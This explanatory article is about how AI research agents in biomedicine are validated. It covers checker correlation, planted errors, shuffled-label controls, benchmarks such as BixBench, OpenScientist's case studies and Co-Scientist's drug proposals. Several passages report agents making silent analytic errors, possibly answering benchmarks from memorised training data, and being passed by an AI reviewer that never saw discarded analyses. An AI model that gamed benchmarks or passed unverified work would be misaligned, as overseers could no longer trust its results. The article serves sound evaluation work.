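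A critic may run on the same language model as the agent it reviews, or on one trained on largely the same text. It may also see only what the agent reported. In Miao and colleagues' experiment with opposing beliefs, an AI reviewer approved most of the reports without seeing the analyses that the agents had discarded.

The cost of shared faults is easy to calculate. Suppose two checkers each miss a share m of all errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The share of errors that both miss is:

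$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \rho\, m(1 - m)$

If two checkers each miss 10% of errors and their misses are independent, the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0 and only 1% of errors get past both. If ρ is 0.5, 5.5% get past both (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09), and the second checker misses 55% of the errors that the first missed, instead of 10%. If ρ is 1, the second checker catches none of the errors that the first missed.

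Researchers can measure ρ, the correlation between two checkers' misses, by planting known errors. They can't measure it from ordinary work, because nobody sees the errors that both checkers miss. Suppose they plant 200 errors and each checker misses 20. If the checkers are independent, they should have about 2 misses in common. If they have 11 in common, ρ is 0.5.

To make their errors less correlated, checkers have to differ in something that causes errors. Using a second copy of the same model with a new prompt reduces the correlation very little. A different model is better, but it may still receive the same wrongly matched record. Fixed code, a separate data source or a person usually differs more. GeneAgent falls in between, because it takes its evidence from databases but uses a language model to judge whether that evidence supports the claim.

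Separate data sources may also overlap. Dutta and colleagues compared ARGUS's results with AlphaGenome Atlas, a large set of computer predictions about variants. Of the four transcription factors, FOXA1 had the largest predicted change, which fits the experiments in ADASTRA. But the Atlas and ADASTRA both rely on ChIP-seq, a method for finding where proteins attach to DNA, and may share some experiments. Dutta and colleagues left the Atlas out of ARGUS's verdicts.

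Corpas and colleagues recommend combining checks that work at different points in an analysis. CellAtria restricts the agent to a standard pipeline from the start. AutoBA writes its own code and repairs it when it fails to run. In Bio-Copilot, groups of agents look for inconsistencies in each other's plans, and ClawBio relies on outsiders to audit its library. AutoBA's repairs begin only when the code fails, so they miss analyses that run normally but return a wrong answer. Corpas and colleagues nevertheless present the repairs as an answer to these silent failures. Evaluations of AutoBA found pipelines that left out critical steps or used the wrong tools for the data.

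### Replaying a run

Corpas and colleagues also want every agent to have a replay mode. A replay program carries out the logged decisions in order instead of having the language model make them again. The result should match the original. If it doesn't, something missing from the log affected the original run, such as an unrecorded random number or the contents of a database that has since changed. An exact replay requires saved copies of the data and a record of software versions and random seeds.

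A reviewer can also change one step and replay the rest, for example by removing duplicate patients to see how much the result changes. Running the agent again from the start instead tests whether it would make the same choices.

Replaying an analysis cannot show whether the analytical choices were right. Reviewers checked every script in OpenScientist's analysis of an Alzheimer's study and found that the output matched the reported results. But in earlier runs, OpenScientist had treated missing brain scans as normal ones, and an exact replay of those runs would have repeated the mistake.

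### Faulty inputs, planted errors and shuffled labels

Tests with faulty inputs show whether an agent stops when it should. Developers can start with an empty file, which would have exposed ClawBio's "all-normal" drug report before its release. A valid file with some values missing is a harder test.

Corpas and colleagues propose a similar test in which developers replace one tool's output during a run with an error or an absurd value and see whether the agent changes its plan. Developers can also give the agent data its tools were not designed for, such as data from diseased tissue when a tool learned to recognise cell types in healthy tissue. Corpas and colleagues expect current agents to finish such an analysis without issuing a warning.

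To test an agent with planted errors, developers start with a dataset whose correct analysis they know. They might duplicate some patients, swap the alleles in one file or label a standard error as a standard deviation, and then count how many of these faults the agent reports. They also need to test the agent on clean datasets, because an agent that always reported these faults would catch every planted error.

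Developers need to plant many errors to show that an agent rarely misses them. If an agent catches all of 30 planted errors, its true miss rate could still be nearly 10%, because an agent with that rate would catch all 30 about 5% of the time. To show that the rate is below 1%, the agent would have to catch all of about 300. Even then, the result applies only to the kinds of error that the developers thought to plant.

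Researchers can shuffle labels to create a negative control, a test on data with no real effect, so any finding is false. To test a claim about cancer stages, for example, they randomly reassign the stages among the patients and leave everything else unchanged. They repeat this many times because a single shuffle cannot measure the false positive rate. If the agent reports a finding in 30 of 100 shuffled datasets, its false positive rate is about 30%, regardless of the p-values it reports.

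The shuffling has to follow the structure of the data. If a study compares sick and healthy donors using thousands of cells from eight donors, the researchers should shuffle the donors. Shuffling individual cells would hide the similarity between cells from the same person.

A held-out cohort tests whether the agent can find an effect that is really there. The test works best when the agent cannot read the cohort's data and only receives a score from a separate program. Every score reveals a little about the hidden data, so an agent that can submit fifty versions of a model may fit that data by trial and error.

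### BixBench and its successors

Developers often use public benchmarks to compare different agents on the same tasks. The original BixBench benchmark contains 205 questions from 61 realistic biological analyses. The agent has to examine the data, write code and answer without multiple-choice options. Ahn reports scores of about 15% to 21% for two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Scores have risen steeply since then. LLM Stats' *BixBench Leaderboard* lists GPT-5.5 at 80.5%, and in tests by Kinas and colleagues, BioResearcher and Claude Code both scored about 90%. Some of the improvement may come from better questions. *Skill-Augmented Frontier Agents Nearly Saturate BixBench-Verified-50* used a 50-question set whose curators had removed or reworded ambiguous questions. With a library of scientific skills, GPT-5.4 answered 44 correctly and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 42. A score of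 44 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate between 76% and 94%.

Whole studies are much harder. Edison Scientific's *BixBench3* (2026) has 20 tasks, each taken from a published paper. The agent receives the research objective, a general plan and the raw data, and has to build the complete analysis. A program then compares 138 outputs, such as tables of gene activity, with those from the original studies. In late November 2026, the leaderboard included these results:

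| Model | Average score (maximum 1) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.523 | $59.27 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.515 | $65.07 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.492 | $44.23 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.470 | $13.46 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.369 | $1.18 |

The best agent got only about half the marks. With 20 tasks, the differences between the top models could easily be due to chance. An agent may also lose marks for using a defensible method that the original researchers did not use, so the score is not quite an error rate.

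BixBench has a similar limitation, since it grades agents on whether their conclusions match those of scientists, as Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* points out. Anthropic created its own benchmark, BioMysteryBench, to test whether models can find creative solutions to messy problems with real data. In early November, Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026) ranked Claude Sonnet 5.5, also made by Anthropic, first with 81.1%, narrowly ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol with 79.6%.

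An agent may also score well by recalling answers from its training data. The BixBench questions have been public since 2025, and the answers to the BixBench3 tasks are in published papers that the training data may include. If an agent answers 80 of 100 questions correctly but had memorized the answers to 30 of them, it worked out only 50 of the other 70, or 71%. One of the three set-ups in the 50-question test also had web access, so it could in principle have searched for the source papers.

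To test whether an agent is answering from memory, researchers can alter the data so that the correct answer changes. An agent that still gives the published answer is not relying on the data. Researchers can also test the agent on material from after the model's training. GeneAgent's gene sets came from databases released in 2023 and 2024, while GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. This precaution is useful but incomplete, because a new database release still contains many old entries.

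Corpas and colleagues recommend that benchmark organisers keep some questions secret until a developer submits a system, and replace them from time to time. Otherwise, developers will tune their systems to the test.

### OpenScientist

OpenScientist shows how much these tests can reveal, because its developers tried several and published many of the errors. Roberts and colleagues described four main case studies in a March 2026 preprint, all run on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The November version in *Nature Medicine* has five, according to Frontier.

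In the first, OpenScientist received a grant application and data on 325 people, and had to run the analyses planned in the application. Everyone had given blood and had a brain scan for amyloid, a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease. Like a separate human analysis, OpenScientist found that the blood measure %p-tau217 was best at identifying people with amyloid. Scripps AI Enablement reports that this took 40 minutes, compared with several weeks for the human team.

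The researchers ran OpenScientist ten times, improving their instructions and the data along the way, and published the result of the last run. In earlier runs, OpenScientist treated empty cells as zeros, so it counted people with no scan result as having no amyloid. It also counted duplicate records as different people, took its amyloid cut-off from the literature instead of the study plan, and applied its conclusions to a larger group than the one it had analysed.

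The empty cells could have distorted the result without an obvious sign of error. Suppose 100 people have amyloid and 100 do not, and a blood test is positive in 80 of the first group and 20 of the second. Another 50 people have had no scan, and half of them have amyloid. If the agent records all 50 as amyloid-free, that group grows to 150 people, of whom 45 test positive. The false alarm rate appears to rise from 20% to 30%, although the blood test has not changed.

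Roberts and colleagues fixed these problems with explicit instructions and a cleaned dataset. They had a human analysis of the same study for comparison, which a researcher with a new question would not have.

In the second case study, OpenScientist built a model to predict survival from blood proteins in 500 people aged 18 to 99. The researchers measured accuracy with the c-index, roughly the share of pairs of people in which the model correctly predicts who will die first. Random guessing gives 0.5. In the preprint, OpenScientist's model scored 0.796, compared with 0.615 for a model that used only age and sex. OpenScientist's model ranked third among published models tested on the same data.

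That baseline is surprisingly low, because age usually predicts death well in a group with such a wide age range. A reviewer would want to know why before crediting the proteins with the whole improvement. Experts also found that OpenScientist missed several key papers and made overconfident claims about how some of the proteins affect ageing.

The two versions differ on the test data. In the preprint, the agent received one file and instructions to use half for training and half for testing, so it had access to the test half. According to Frontier, the agent in the *Nature Medicine* test predicted survival in a hidden evaluation cohort. A hidden cohort is much better evidence because the agent cannot adjust its model to fit data it has never seen.

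In the third case study, OpenScientist compared brain cells with and without the tangles of tau protein that occur in Alzheimer's. It proposed that cells with tangles have trouble controlling the acidity of their lysosomes, the compartments that break down waste, because certain channels are less active. An expert recalculated the changes in gene activity and got almost the same numbers (correlation 0.983).

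The statistics behind the proposal were weaker. The cells came from only eight donors, but the main analysis treated each cell as independent. OpenScientist noted this limitation and checked whether the donors were consistent, but did not suggest a better method. It also included the gene TMEM175 in its explanation because the gene's activity had fallen by a statistically significant amount, although the drop was only about 1%. This is probably related to the first problem, since treating cells as independent makes even tiny differences significant. No experiment has tested the proposed mechanism.

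The fourth case study included the negative control. OpenScientist analysed gene activity in 99 samples from the stages of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and formed four hypotheses. It then tested them on an outside dataset of 162 samples and on a copy of that dataset with shuffled disease stages. The researchers did not reveal the shuffling.

With the real data, OpenScientist supported the hypotheses that failure of the cell's response to misfolded proteins drives the disease, that many genes change between stages, and that some of the genes are possible drug targets. The evidence for the first was weak. The two genes OpenScientist cited had correlations of −0.22 and −0.25 with disease stage, which account for only about 5% and 6% of the variation and do not establish a cause.

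Some hypotheses remained statistically supported after the data were shuffled, according to the preprint's discussion section. This is less reassuring than the abstract, which states that OpenScientist distinguished true signal from randomised controls. The results section reports no support for these three hypotheses in the shuffled data. Frontier's summary of the *Nature Medicine* version refers more accurately to an "attenuated signal".

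OpenScientist still found 582 significant gene differences in the shuffled data, compared with 6,653 in the real data. When there is no real effect, a correction for false discoveries should usually leave no significant differences, yet 40% of the comparisons between stages had more than 50. One unlucky shuffle could explain this, because the comparisons share patients, but so could a fault in the analysis. Repeating the shuffle many times would show which is more likely.

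OpenScientist rejected its remaining hypothesis, that the biggest change occurs between the second and third stages of the disease. In the real data, it found 615 gene differences between the first and second stages and 268 between the second and third. Roberts and colleagues call this a genuine biological insight and say that the shuffled data replicated it, with 112 and 27 differences. But shuffling removes the biological signal, so a pattern that appears even more strongly in the shuffled data may have nothing to do with the disease. It may instead come from the number of patients at each stage, because larger groups produce more significant results and shuffling leaves the group sizes unchanged.

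OpenScientist did notice a problem with the shuffled dataset. It reported a signal-to-noise ratio 6.9 times lower than in the real one, suspected a fault in the data processing, and recommended processing the data differently "to recover biological signal". Roberts and colleagues present this as appropriate caution, but the advice assumes that a signal exists. A researcher who followed it might try one method after another until a pattern appeared. The agent also had the real dataset for comparison, and might not have noticed the problem without it.

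The fifth case study, which appears only in the *Nature Medicine* version, was a blinded comparison on protein data with the analysis specified in advance. OpenScientist's results agreed with those of an independent human analysis. This design is stronger than that of the Alzheimer's study, where the researchers revised their instructions after seeing the errors.

Roberts and colleagues also report that OpenScientist did not correct for multiple tests across its rounds of analysis, and that some of its skills used unsuitable statistics for gene-activity counts. They conclude that OpenScientist still needs expert oversight, especially for claims about mechanisms and causes. Frontier notes that none of the case studies compared what researchers discover with and without the system.

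### Three tiers of validation

An agent that suggests experiments needs less testing than one whose results could affect a patient. Corpas and colleagues propose three tiers:

| Tier | Purpose | Required checks | Tolerance for error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research grade | Exploring hypotheses | Software tests, empty and malformed files, basic logs, and a researcher's review of every output | False positives are tolerable if the researcher catches them |
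| Benchmarked | Publishable analyses | All research-grade checks, plus independent tests on public reference data, with confidence intervals and a list of known failures | Results must be reproducible on other computer systems |
| Clinical grade | Diagnosis and patient care | All benchmarked checks, plus tests at several independent sites, fixed software versions, a full audit trail and regulatory review | Almost no missed diagnoses |

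Under this scheme, the software should stop an agent from using a research-grade skill for clinical work unless someone explicitly overrides the restriction. Tests at outside sites count only if the developers have not already used those sites to tune the system.

The tiers apply to individual skills, but two well-tested skills can still give a wrong answer together if they use different versions of the human genome. Developers therefore also need to test the combinations that an agent is likely to choose.

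Corpas and colleagues used the tiers to classify CellAtria, AutoBA, Bio-Copilot and ClawBio, the last of which Corpas created. They considered only published evidence, so a system with unpublished tests could deserve a higher tier. They placed all four in the research-grade tier. CellAtria and Bio-Copilot were approaching the benchmarked tier, but CellAtria had no published results on public reference data with confidence intervals, and Bio-Copilot's benchmarks were its developers' own. Clinical use would require tests at several independent sites, and none had been published for any of the four systems.

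## Confirming a finding with new data, experiments and trials

An agent that does well on benchmarks and negative controls can still be wrong about a particular gene or drug. To confirm a finding, researchers need evidence that the agent did not use to reach it. They can look for the same pattern in another group of people, check a prediction against later events, test a drug on cells or animals, or run a randomised trial. The evidence generally gets stronger in that order, but also takes longer and costs more to collect.

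### A second cohort

Replication means finding the same effect in independent data with the analysis fixed beforehand. It is a good way to remove chance findings. In the earlier example, a search through 1,000 genes gave about 58 significant results, of which only 8 were true. Suppose researchers test those 58 genes in a second cohort with 80% power and require a significant effect in the same direction. About 6 of the 8 true results will pass, along with about 1 of the 50 false ones. This raises the share of findings that are true from 14% to about 84%.

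A real effect can also fail the second test, because the first estimate was probably too large. If the true effect is twice its standard error, about half of studies of that size will find a significant effect. These will mostly be studies in which chance made the effect look larger, and their estimates will be about 39% too high on average. If researchers use such an estimate to plan a replication with 80% power, its real power will be only about 52%, so they need a larger second cohort than the first result suggests.

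Replication does not remove errors that both cohorts share. If the agent's code counts people without a brain scan as healthy, it will do so in both datasets. A drug that doctors everywhere give to their sickest patients will look harmful in every cohort. A cohort from another health system, with different prescribing habits and ancestry, is therefore a harder test than a second sample from the same hospital.

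### Predictions about later events

Researchers can also have the agent predict something that has not happened yet, such as which of this year's trials will succeed, so that it cannot have fitted its analysis to the results. A correct prediction still does not establish a cause. For example, carrying a cigarette lighter predicts later lung cancer because smokers are more likely to carry one, but the lighter does not cause the cancer.

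It is hard to be sure that a language model's prediction came before the evidence that seems to confirm it. For example, the Virtual Biotech used data from before January 2025 to evaluate the protein B7-H3 as a target for lung cancer drugs, and proposed an antibody-drug conjugate. In August 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave breakthrough therapy designation to ifinatamab deruxtecan, a conjugate against B7-H3. The system's developers count this as independent support for the proposal. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford researchers develop AI scientists for therapeutic discovery* (2026) goes further, reporting that Merck "independently arrived at the same discovery" months after the agents did.

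Trial registries contradict that account. ClinicalTrials.gov first posted the drug's entry, *Study of Ifinatamab Deruxtecan (DS-7300a, I-DXd) in Participants With Advanced Solid Malignant* (2019), on 30 October 2019. The same trial's entry in the Japanese registry jRCT, *Phase I/II, Two-Part, Multicenter First-in-Human Study of Ifinatamab Deruxtecan* (2019), dates from 10 October. Daiichi Sankyo (2019), the Japanese company that discovered the drug, announced the start of the trial that month. Merck signed a deal to join the drug's development in October 2023. The drug had been in human trials for about five years when the agents' data ended.

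Other companies had the same idea even earlier. *B7-H3 (CD276)*, a July 2026 review, describes several similar conjugates, including ABBV-155, whose first trial included patients with lung cancer. The first trials of ABBV-155 and another conjugate, MGC018, have lower ClinicalTrials.gov numbers than Daiichi Sankyo's trial. The registry assigns numbers roughly in order, so both sponsors probably registered their trials first. Plain antibodies against B7-H3 are older still. *B7-H3/CD276*, a 2021 review, lists a trial of one that began in July 2011.

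The January 2025 limit therefore does not hide the answer from the agents. *B7-H3/CD276 Inhibitors*, a review from December 2022, discusses these conjugates as possible treatments for lung cancer and gives early results from 147 patients in the ifinatamab deruxtecan trial. The agents could have found such papers within that limit. The limit also applies only to the data the agents looked up, so the underlying language model may have learned about the drug in training. A model trained after August 2025 could also have learned about the designation.

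Stanford's preprint appeared in February 2026, six months after the designation, so its publication date does not establish whether the work or the designation came first. According to the abstract, the agents also identified "differentiation opportunities". In drug development, these are usually ways for a new drug to stand out from its competitors, which suggests that the agents had information about existing competitors.

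### What the designation covers

The designation is for adults with extensive-stage small-cell lung cancer that has progressed during or after platinum-based chemotherapy, according to Daiichi Sankyo's *Ifinatamab Deruxtecan Granted Priority Review in the U.S. for Adult Patients*. Small-cell tumours make up about 12% of US lung cancers. The Virtual Biotech's abstract describes B7-H3 as a lung cancer target without naming a type, so the designation supports only part of that description.

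The FDA grants breakthrough designation when early evidence suggests that a drug may be substantially better than existing treatments. The designation speeds up development but does not establish that the drug works. Much of the evidence in this case came from the Phase 2 trial IDeate-Lung01, which enrolled 187 patients. *B7-H3 ADCs Show Promise Across Lung, Prostate, and Gynecologic Cancers* (Doherty, 2026) reports that 48.2% of patients responded, median survival was 10.3 months and 62.0% had severe adverse events. The trial randomised patients only between two doses of the same drug, so it had no group on another treatment and cannot show that the drug lengthens life.

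In September 2026, Merck and Daiichi Sankyo withdrew their US application for ifinatamab deruxtecan, a drug against B7-H3, in previously treated extensive-stage small cell lung cancer. The FDA had indicated that the data did not meet the requirements for accelerated approval, according to Daiichi Sankyo's *Ifinatamab Deruxtecan Biologics License Application for Certain Patients with Previously Treated Extensive-Stage*. No drug against B7-H3 has been approved yet (OncLive, *Ifinatamab Deruxtecan BLA Voluntarily Withdrawn in Previously Treated Extensive-Stage SCLC*, 2026). The withdrawal doesn't show that B7-H3 is the wrong target. A Phase 3 trial comparing the drug with chemotherapy is still enrolling patients, and Fidler (2026) reports in *Merck, Daiichi end plans to seek speedy approval of lung cancer ADC* that rival drugs against B7-H3 look promising in the same cancer.

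The match between the agents' proposal and the designation is weak evidence that the agents have good scientific judgement. Suppose an agent with good judgement would propose this strategy 90% of the time, and an agent that only repeats the literature would do so 80% of the time. Someone who thought the agents were equally likely to be either kind should raise the probability of good judgement from 50% to 53%. If nobody had published the idea and the figures were 30% and 2%, the same match would raise it to 94%.

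The agents picked a strategy that several companies had already thought worth testing in patients. This match is a reasonable check on whether their output is sensible, but the agents did not predict a discovery.

### A sound test on later data

A sound test needs a public record of the predictions, made before anyone knows the outcomes. The record should include the exact version of the language model, the date its training data ended and everything the agent could look up. If researchers instead test an agent on past events, those events must have happened after the training data ended, and the agent must have no access to anything published since.

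Researchers should ask what an informed person could already have known when the agent made its prediction. As the B7-H3 case shows, checking that the prediction came before the official decision is not enough. A trial's result may appear in a conference abstract months before the paper, and a regulator's decision may be easy to guess from published results.

They also need many predictions, including the ones that failed. If 30% of trials succeed, an agent that picks ten at random has a 97% chance of picking at least one success, which its developers could then present as a validation. An agent that picks 20 at random would get 10 or more successes only about 5% of the time, so a result that good would be some evidence of skill.

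If the agent gives probabilities, researchers can score them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome:

$B = \dfrac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - o_i)^2$

Here $p_i$ is the predicted probability of success and $o_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better. If 30% of trials succeed, predicting 30% every time scores about 0.21, so an agent has to score below that to be useful. A fairer baseline would also use facts any analyst can look up, such as the disease and the results of earlier phases. Someone outside the project should decide which trials succeeded, using rules fixed in advance.

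Gottweis and colleagues came closer to such a test with Co-Scientist, Google's system for generating hypotheses. They gave it a question in bacterial genetics that a research group had already answered but not published. The question was how certain mobile pieces of DNA, which can carry antibiotic-resistance genes, spread to so many species of bacteria. Co-Scientist took two days, and its top-ranked hypothesis was that these pieces of DNA interact with the tails of different viruses to reach new hosts, which matched the group's unpublished result.

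The model could not have learned the answer from the group's paper, but it may have had access to earlier work that pointed to it. The people who framed the question also knew the answer. A single case also cannot show how often Co-Scientist's top hypothesis is right.

### Experiments in cells and animals

In a laboratory experiment, researchers decide which cells get the drug, so a difference between treated and untreated cells cannot come from a doctor's reasons for prescribing it, and the disease cannot have caused the treatment. Experiments therefore avoid the main weaknesses of patient records, including those that remain after trial emulation. But a drug can kill cancer cells in a dish and still fail in a patient because it never reaches the tumour or because the effective dose harms healthy organs. Animal studies can test for some of these problems, although animals often respond differently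 from people.

Gottweis and colleagues' most detailed experiments were on acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), an aggressive blood cancer. They first used Co-Scientist to look for new uses for 2,300 approved drugs across 34 types of cancer, a total of 78,200 possible pairs. They then gave cancer specialists the 30 top-ranked candidates for AML. The specialists chose five to test, mainly because these drugs act on several processes involved in the disease. An expert took less than an hour to write the initial prompt for the AML study, and the final review took about three hours.

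Three of the five drugs, binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin, inhibited leukaemia cells. The other two, pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate, had little or no effect on the cell line MOLM-13. Three successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate of about 15% to 95%. The result also reflects the choices of both Co-Scientist and the specialists, since nobody tested the 25 candidates that the specialists did not choose. Comparing these drugs with ones chosen by specialists alone, or at random from those that act on similar processes, would have shown how much the system added.

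Gottweis and colleagues then asked Co-Scientist for candidates with no previous laboratory evidence of activity against AML, and gave it no expert feedback. Specialists selected three for testing, and one of them, KIRA6, worked in several cell lines. KIRA6 blocks IRE1α, a protein that helps cells cope with misfolded proteins. It is a laboratory compound, not an approved medicine, so it lacks the safety record that makes repurposing attractive.

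The measure of strength was the IC50, the concentration that inhibits cells by half, so a lower value means a stronger effect. There were four leukaemia cell lines and a control line, TK6, which is not leukaemic. The last column shows how much more sensitive each line was than the control:

| Cell line | IC50 of KIRA6 (nM) | Sensitivity relative to control |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a | 10 | 18 |
| NOMO-1 | 144 | 1.3 |
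| HL-60 | 870 | 0.21 |
| MOLM-13 | 1,750 | 0.10 |
| TK6 (control) | 180 | 1 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold difference for KG-1a as a possible window for safe treatment. However, HL-60 and MOLM-13 were less sensitive than the control cells. The simplest dose–response curve shows what this could mean:

$\text{inhibition} = \dfrac{c}{c + IC_{50}}$

At 180 nM, KIRA6 would inhibit KG-1a by 95% and the control cells by 50%, but MOLM-13 by only 9%. A dose high enough to work against MOLM-13 would do more damage to the control cells.

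The researchers suggest that KIRA6 may work best against primitive, stem-like leukaemia cells such as KG-1a. This would be worth testing in more cell lines, because KG-1a differs from the other three in many ways. Each experiment was repeated three times, which shows that the measurements were consistent, but repeating a test on one cell line is not equivalent to testing cells from three patients. TK6 was also the only control, and healthy bone marrow might respond differently.

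### Drug combinations and an earlier trial

Co-Scientist also proposed seven drug combinations, which the researchers tested in MOLM-13 and KG-1a. They were looking for synergy, where drugs do more together than their separate effects would predict. For pairs, they used the combination index:

$CI = \dfrac{d_1}{D_1} + \dfrac{d_2}{D_2}$

Here $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the doses of the two drugs that together produce a given effect, and $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the doses that produce the same effect when each drug is used alone. If the effect takes 100 nM of either drug alone but 30 nM of each in combination, the index is 0.6. An index below 1 counts as synergy.

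Five of the seven combinations were synergistic in MOLM-13 and three in KG-1a, but only two, palbociclib with selinexor and a three-drug combination, were synergistic in both. The choice of cells therefore strongly affects which combinations look promising, and leukaemias vary far more between patients than between these two cell lines.

A drug that is potent in cell lines may still have limited benefit in patients. Binimetinib's IC50 was as low as 2 nM in three of the four leukaemia lines and much higher in the control. But in an earlier Phase 2 trial, binimetinib alone had limited benefit in heavily treated patients whose AML had mutations in RAS genes. Co-Scientist suggested trying it as a first treatment instead, without selecting patients by their mutations.

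In a later analysis of possible clinical uses, however, Co-Scientist recommended binimetinib for frail patients who had already had many treatments, on the grounds that it should interact less with the antifungal medicines they often take. Even if so, that would not make binimetinib effective in a group similar to the one in which it had done poorly. The cell experiments cannot show whether it would work in these patients, and Gottweis and colleagues say that such experiments do not replace animal studies and clinical trials.

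### Liver fibrosis and macular degeneration

The researchers asked Co-Scientist for drug targets for liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue in the liver. They limited the search to proteins that control gene activity by chemically modifying DNA or the proteins around it. Experts selected the three top-ranked targets, and Co-Scientist identified drugs that act on them. The researchers tested the drugs on liver organoids, small clusters of human cells that reproduce some of the liver's structure. Drugs against two of the three targets significantly reduced fibrosis without poisoning the cells. One of these drugs was vorinostat, an approved cancer drug.

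An organoid is more realistic than a single cell line because it contains several types of liver cell that can interact. But it has no blood supply or connection to the rest of the body. Scarring in patients also develops over years, so a drug that works in an organoid might have to be safe for long-term use, a much higher standard than cancer drugs have to meet.

Robin, FutureHouse's system, also analysed the laboratory results and proposed the next experiment. According to its developers, it suggested treating dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, by helping the cells behind the retina clear waste. It chose ripasudil, a glaucoma drug that blocks ROCK enzymes. People carried out the experiments, and ripasudil increased waste uptake in cultured cells. Robin then proposed measuring gene activity, and the results showed increased activity of ABCA1, a gene for a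 pump that removes fats from cells.

This is evidence that ripasudil changes how cultured cells behave, but it doesn't show that the change in ABCA1 caused the increased uptake. Researchers could test that by disabling the gene and seeing whether the drug still increased uptake. They would also have to show that enough of the drug reaches the back of the eye and that clearing more waste protects patients' sight.

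### How new were the proposals?

An experiment can confirm that a drug has an effect without showing that the idea was new. Robin's developers wrote in their 2025 preprint that nobody had proposed ripasudil for dry macular degeneration. The claim is narrow, because researchers had already studied other ROCK inhibitors for other eye diseases, including wet macular degeneration. A researcher outside the liver fibrosis project raised a similar objection to its proposals in 2025, telling New Scientist that the drugs were already known to reduce fibrosis.

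Co-Scientist rated the idea of using KIRA6 in AML as moderately novel, because researchers had already explored IRE1α as a target in AML but had not tried this compound. The system depends on web searches for such judgements. When Gottweis and colleagues gave it ideas that were already published, it rated their novelty at 6.14 out of 10 without search and 2.38 with it. Even with search, it relies on open-access papers, so it can mistake an idea published in a subscription journal for a new one.

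Users can also give a model unpublished ideas. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* in The New York Times, a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Laboratory tests can show whether the enzymes work, but to determine where the idea came from, investigators would need records of what the researchers gave the model and what information it used.

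### Randomised trials and AI's record in the clinic

A randomised trial removes confounding, but a small one can still give a false result by chance, and a short one can miss late harms. A trial may also measure a laboratory value that has little to do with how patients feel or how long they live. A successful trial also does not show that the reasoning behind the drug was right.

A trial can show that a drug works without showing why, as happened with baricitinib. In early 2020, researchers at the company BenevolentAI used a database of biomedical links, built partly by machine learning, to look for existing drugs that might treat COVID-19. They proposed baricitinib, an arthritis drug, because it might both block the virus from entering cells and reduce inflammation. The RECOVERY trial later assigned 8,156 hospital patients to usual care with or without the drug. Within 28 days, 12.4% of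 those assigned baricitinib had died, compared with 13.6% of those assigned usual care alone. The FDA approved baricitinib for some hospital patients with COVID-19 in 2022. The trial showed that the drug reduced deaths, but not whether blocking the virus from entering cells contributed.

Baricitinib is an AI-assisted success, but it came from earlier machine learning and a human-led search, not from a research agent. Rentosertib, a drug for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, also didn't come from a research agent. Insilico Medicine used machine learning to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren et al., 2025) reported a 12-week Phase 2a trial in 71 patients. The amount of air that patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98.4 ml on the highest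 dose and fell by an average of 20.3 ml on placebo.

That is encouraging, but the trial mainly tested safety, and each group had fewer than 20 patients. Judging from the confidence intervals for the two averages, the difference of about 119 ml could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 250 ml. A larger and longer trial would have to show that the benefit is real and lasts.

Other projects have failed. BenevolentAI's eczema drug BEN-2293 did not reduce patients' symptoms in a Phase 2a trial in 2023. In 2025, Recursion, which uses machine learning to analyse images of cells, stopped developing REC-994 for a disease of the brain's blood vessels after longer follow-up did not confirm early signs of benefit.

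*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, 2024) reported successes in 21 of 24 completed Phase 1 programmes and 4 of 10 in Phase 2. The Phase 1 rate was higher than the industry's usual rate, which may mean that AI helps to design safer molecules. The Phase 2 rate, which depends more on whether a drug works, was about average, but with only ten programmes the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. The count also combines different uses of AI. If a company uses AI to design a better molecule for a target that biologists identified decades ago, the drug's success does not show that AI can choose targets.

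Research agents have a much shorter record. In their 2026 papers, the Co-Scientist and Robin teams supported their systems' treatment proposals with laboratory experiments, not new trials in patients. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) describes the cycle from hypothesis to experiment and back as "still often anecdotal". To measure how reliable agents are, researchers would need to record every proposal they test, including those that fail in the first cell experiment.

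## Human review of agents' work

Laboratory experiments are slow and expensive, so someone has to choose which of an agent's proposals to test. By then, people have made several other decisions about the project or left them to the agent. Corpas and colleagues describe the researcher's role as shifting from constructing an analysis to evaluating it. They also warn that agents produce results much faster than people can review them, so a research group has to decide how best to use its reviewers' time.

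### What a person can decide at each point

Reviewing a plan takes the least effort, because the agent has not run anything yet. Plans can vary a great deal. In *Verifiable Agentic Science on Public Infrastructure*, 30 agents planned a new analysis of a published study of gene activity in the bacterium *Bacillus cereus*, with ten agents each running on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each plan involved eight choices, such as which reference genome to use and whether to shrink uncertain estimates towards zero. The agents produced 18 different workflows, and 29 of the 30 plans differed from the published workflow. Counting only the five choices that could change the result, there were still 11 different designs.

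A reviewer who approves an agent's analysis plan is choosing one analysis over several others, so they need to know the alternatives and which choices matter. Besides the usual contents of a preregistered plan, it should state what an empty cell means and what result would count against the hypothesis. If OpenScientist's plan had defined a missing brain scan as "unknown", a reviewer could have enforced that rule before the agent counted people without scans as free of amyloid.

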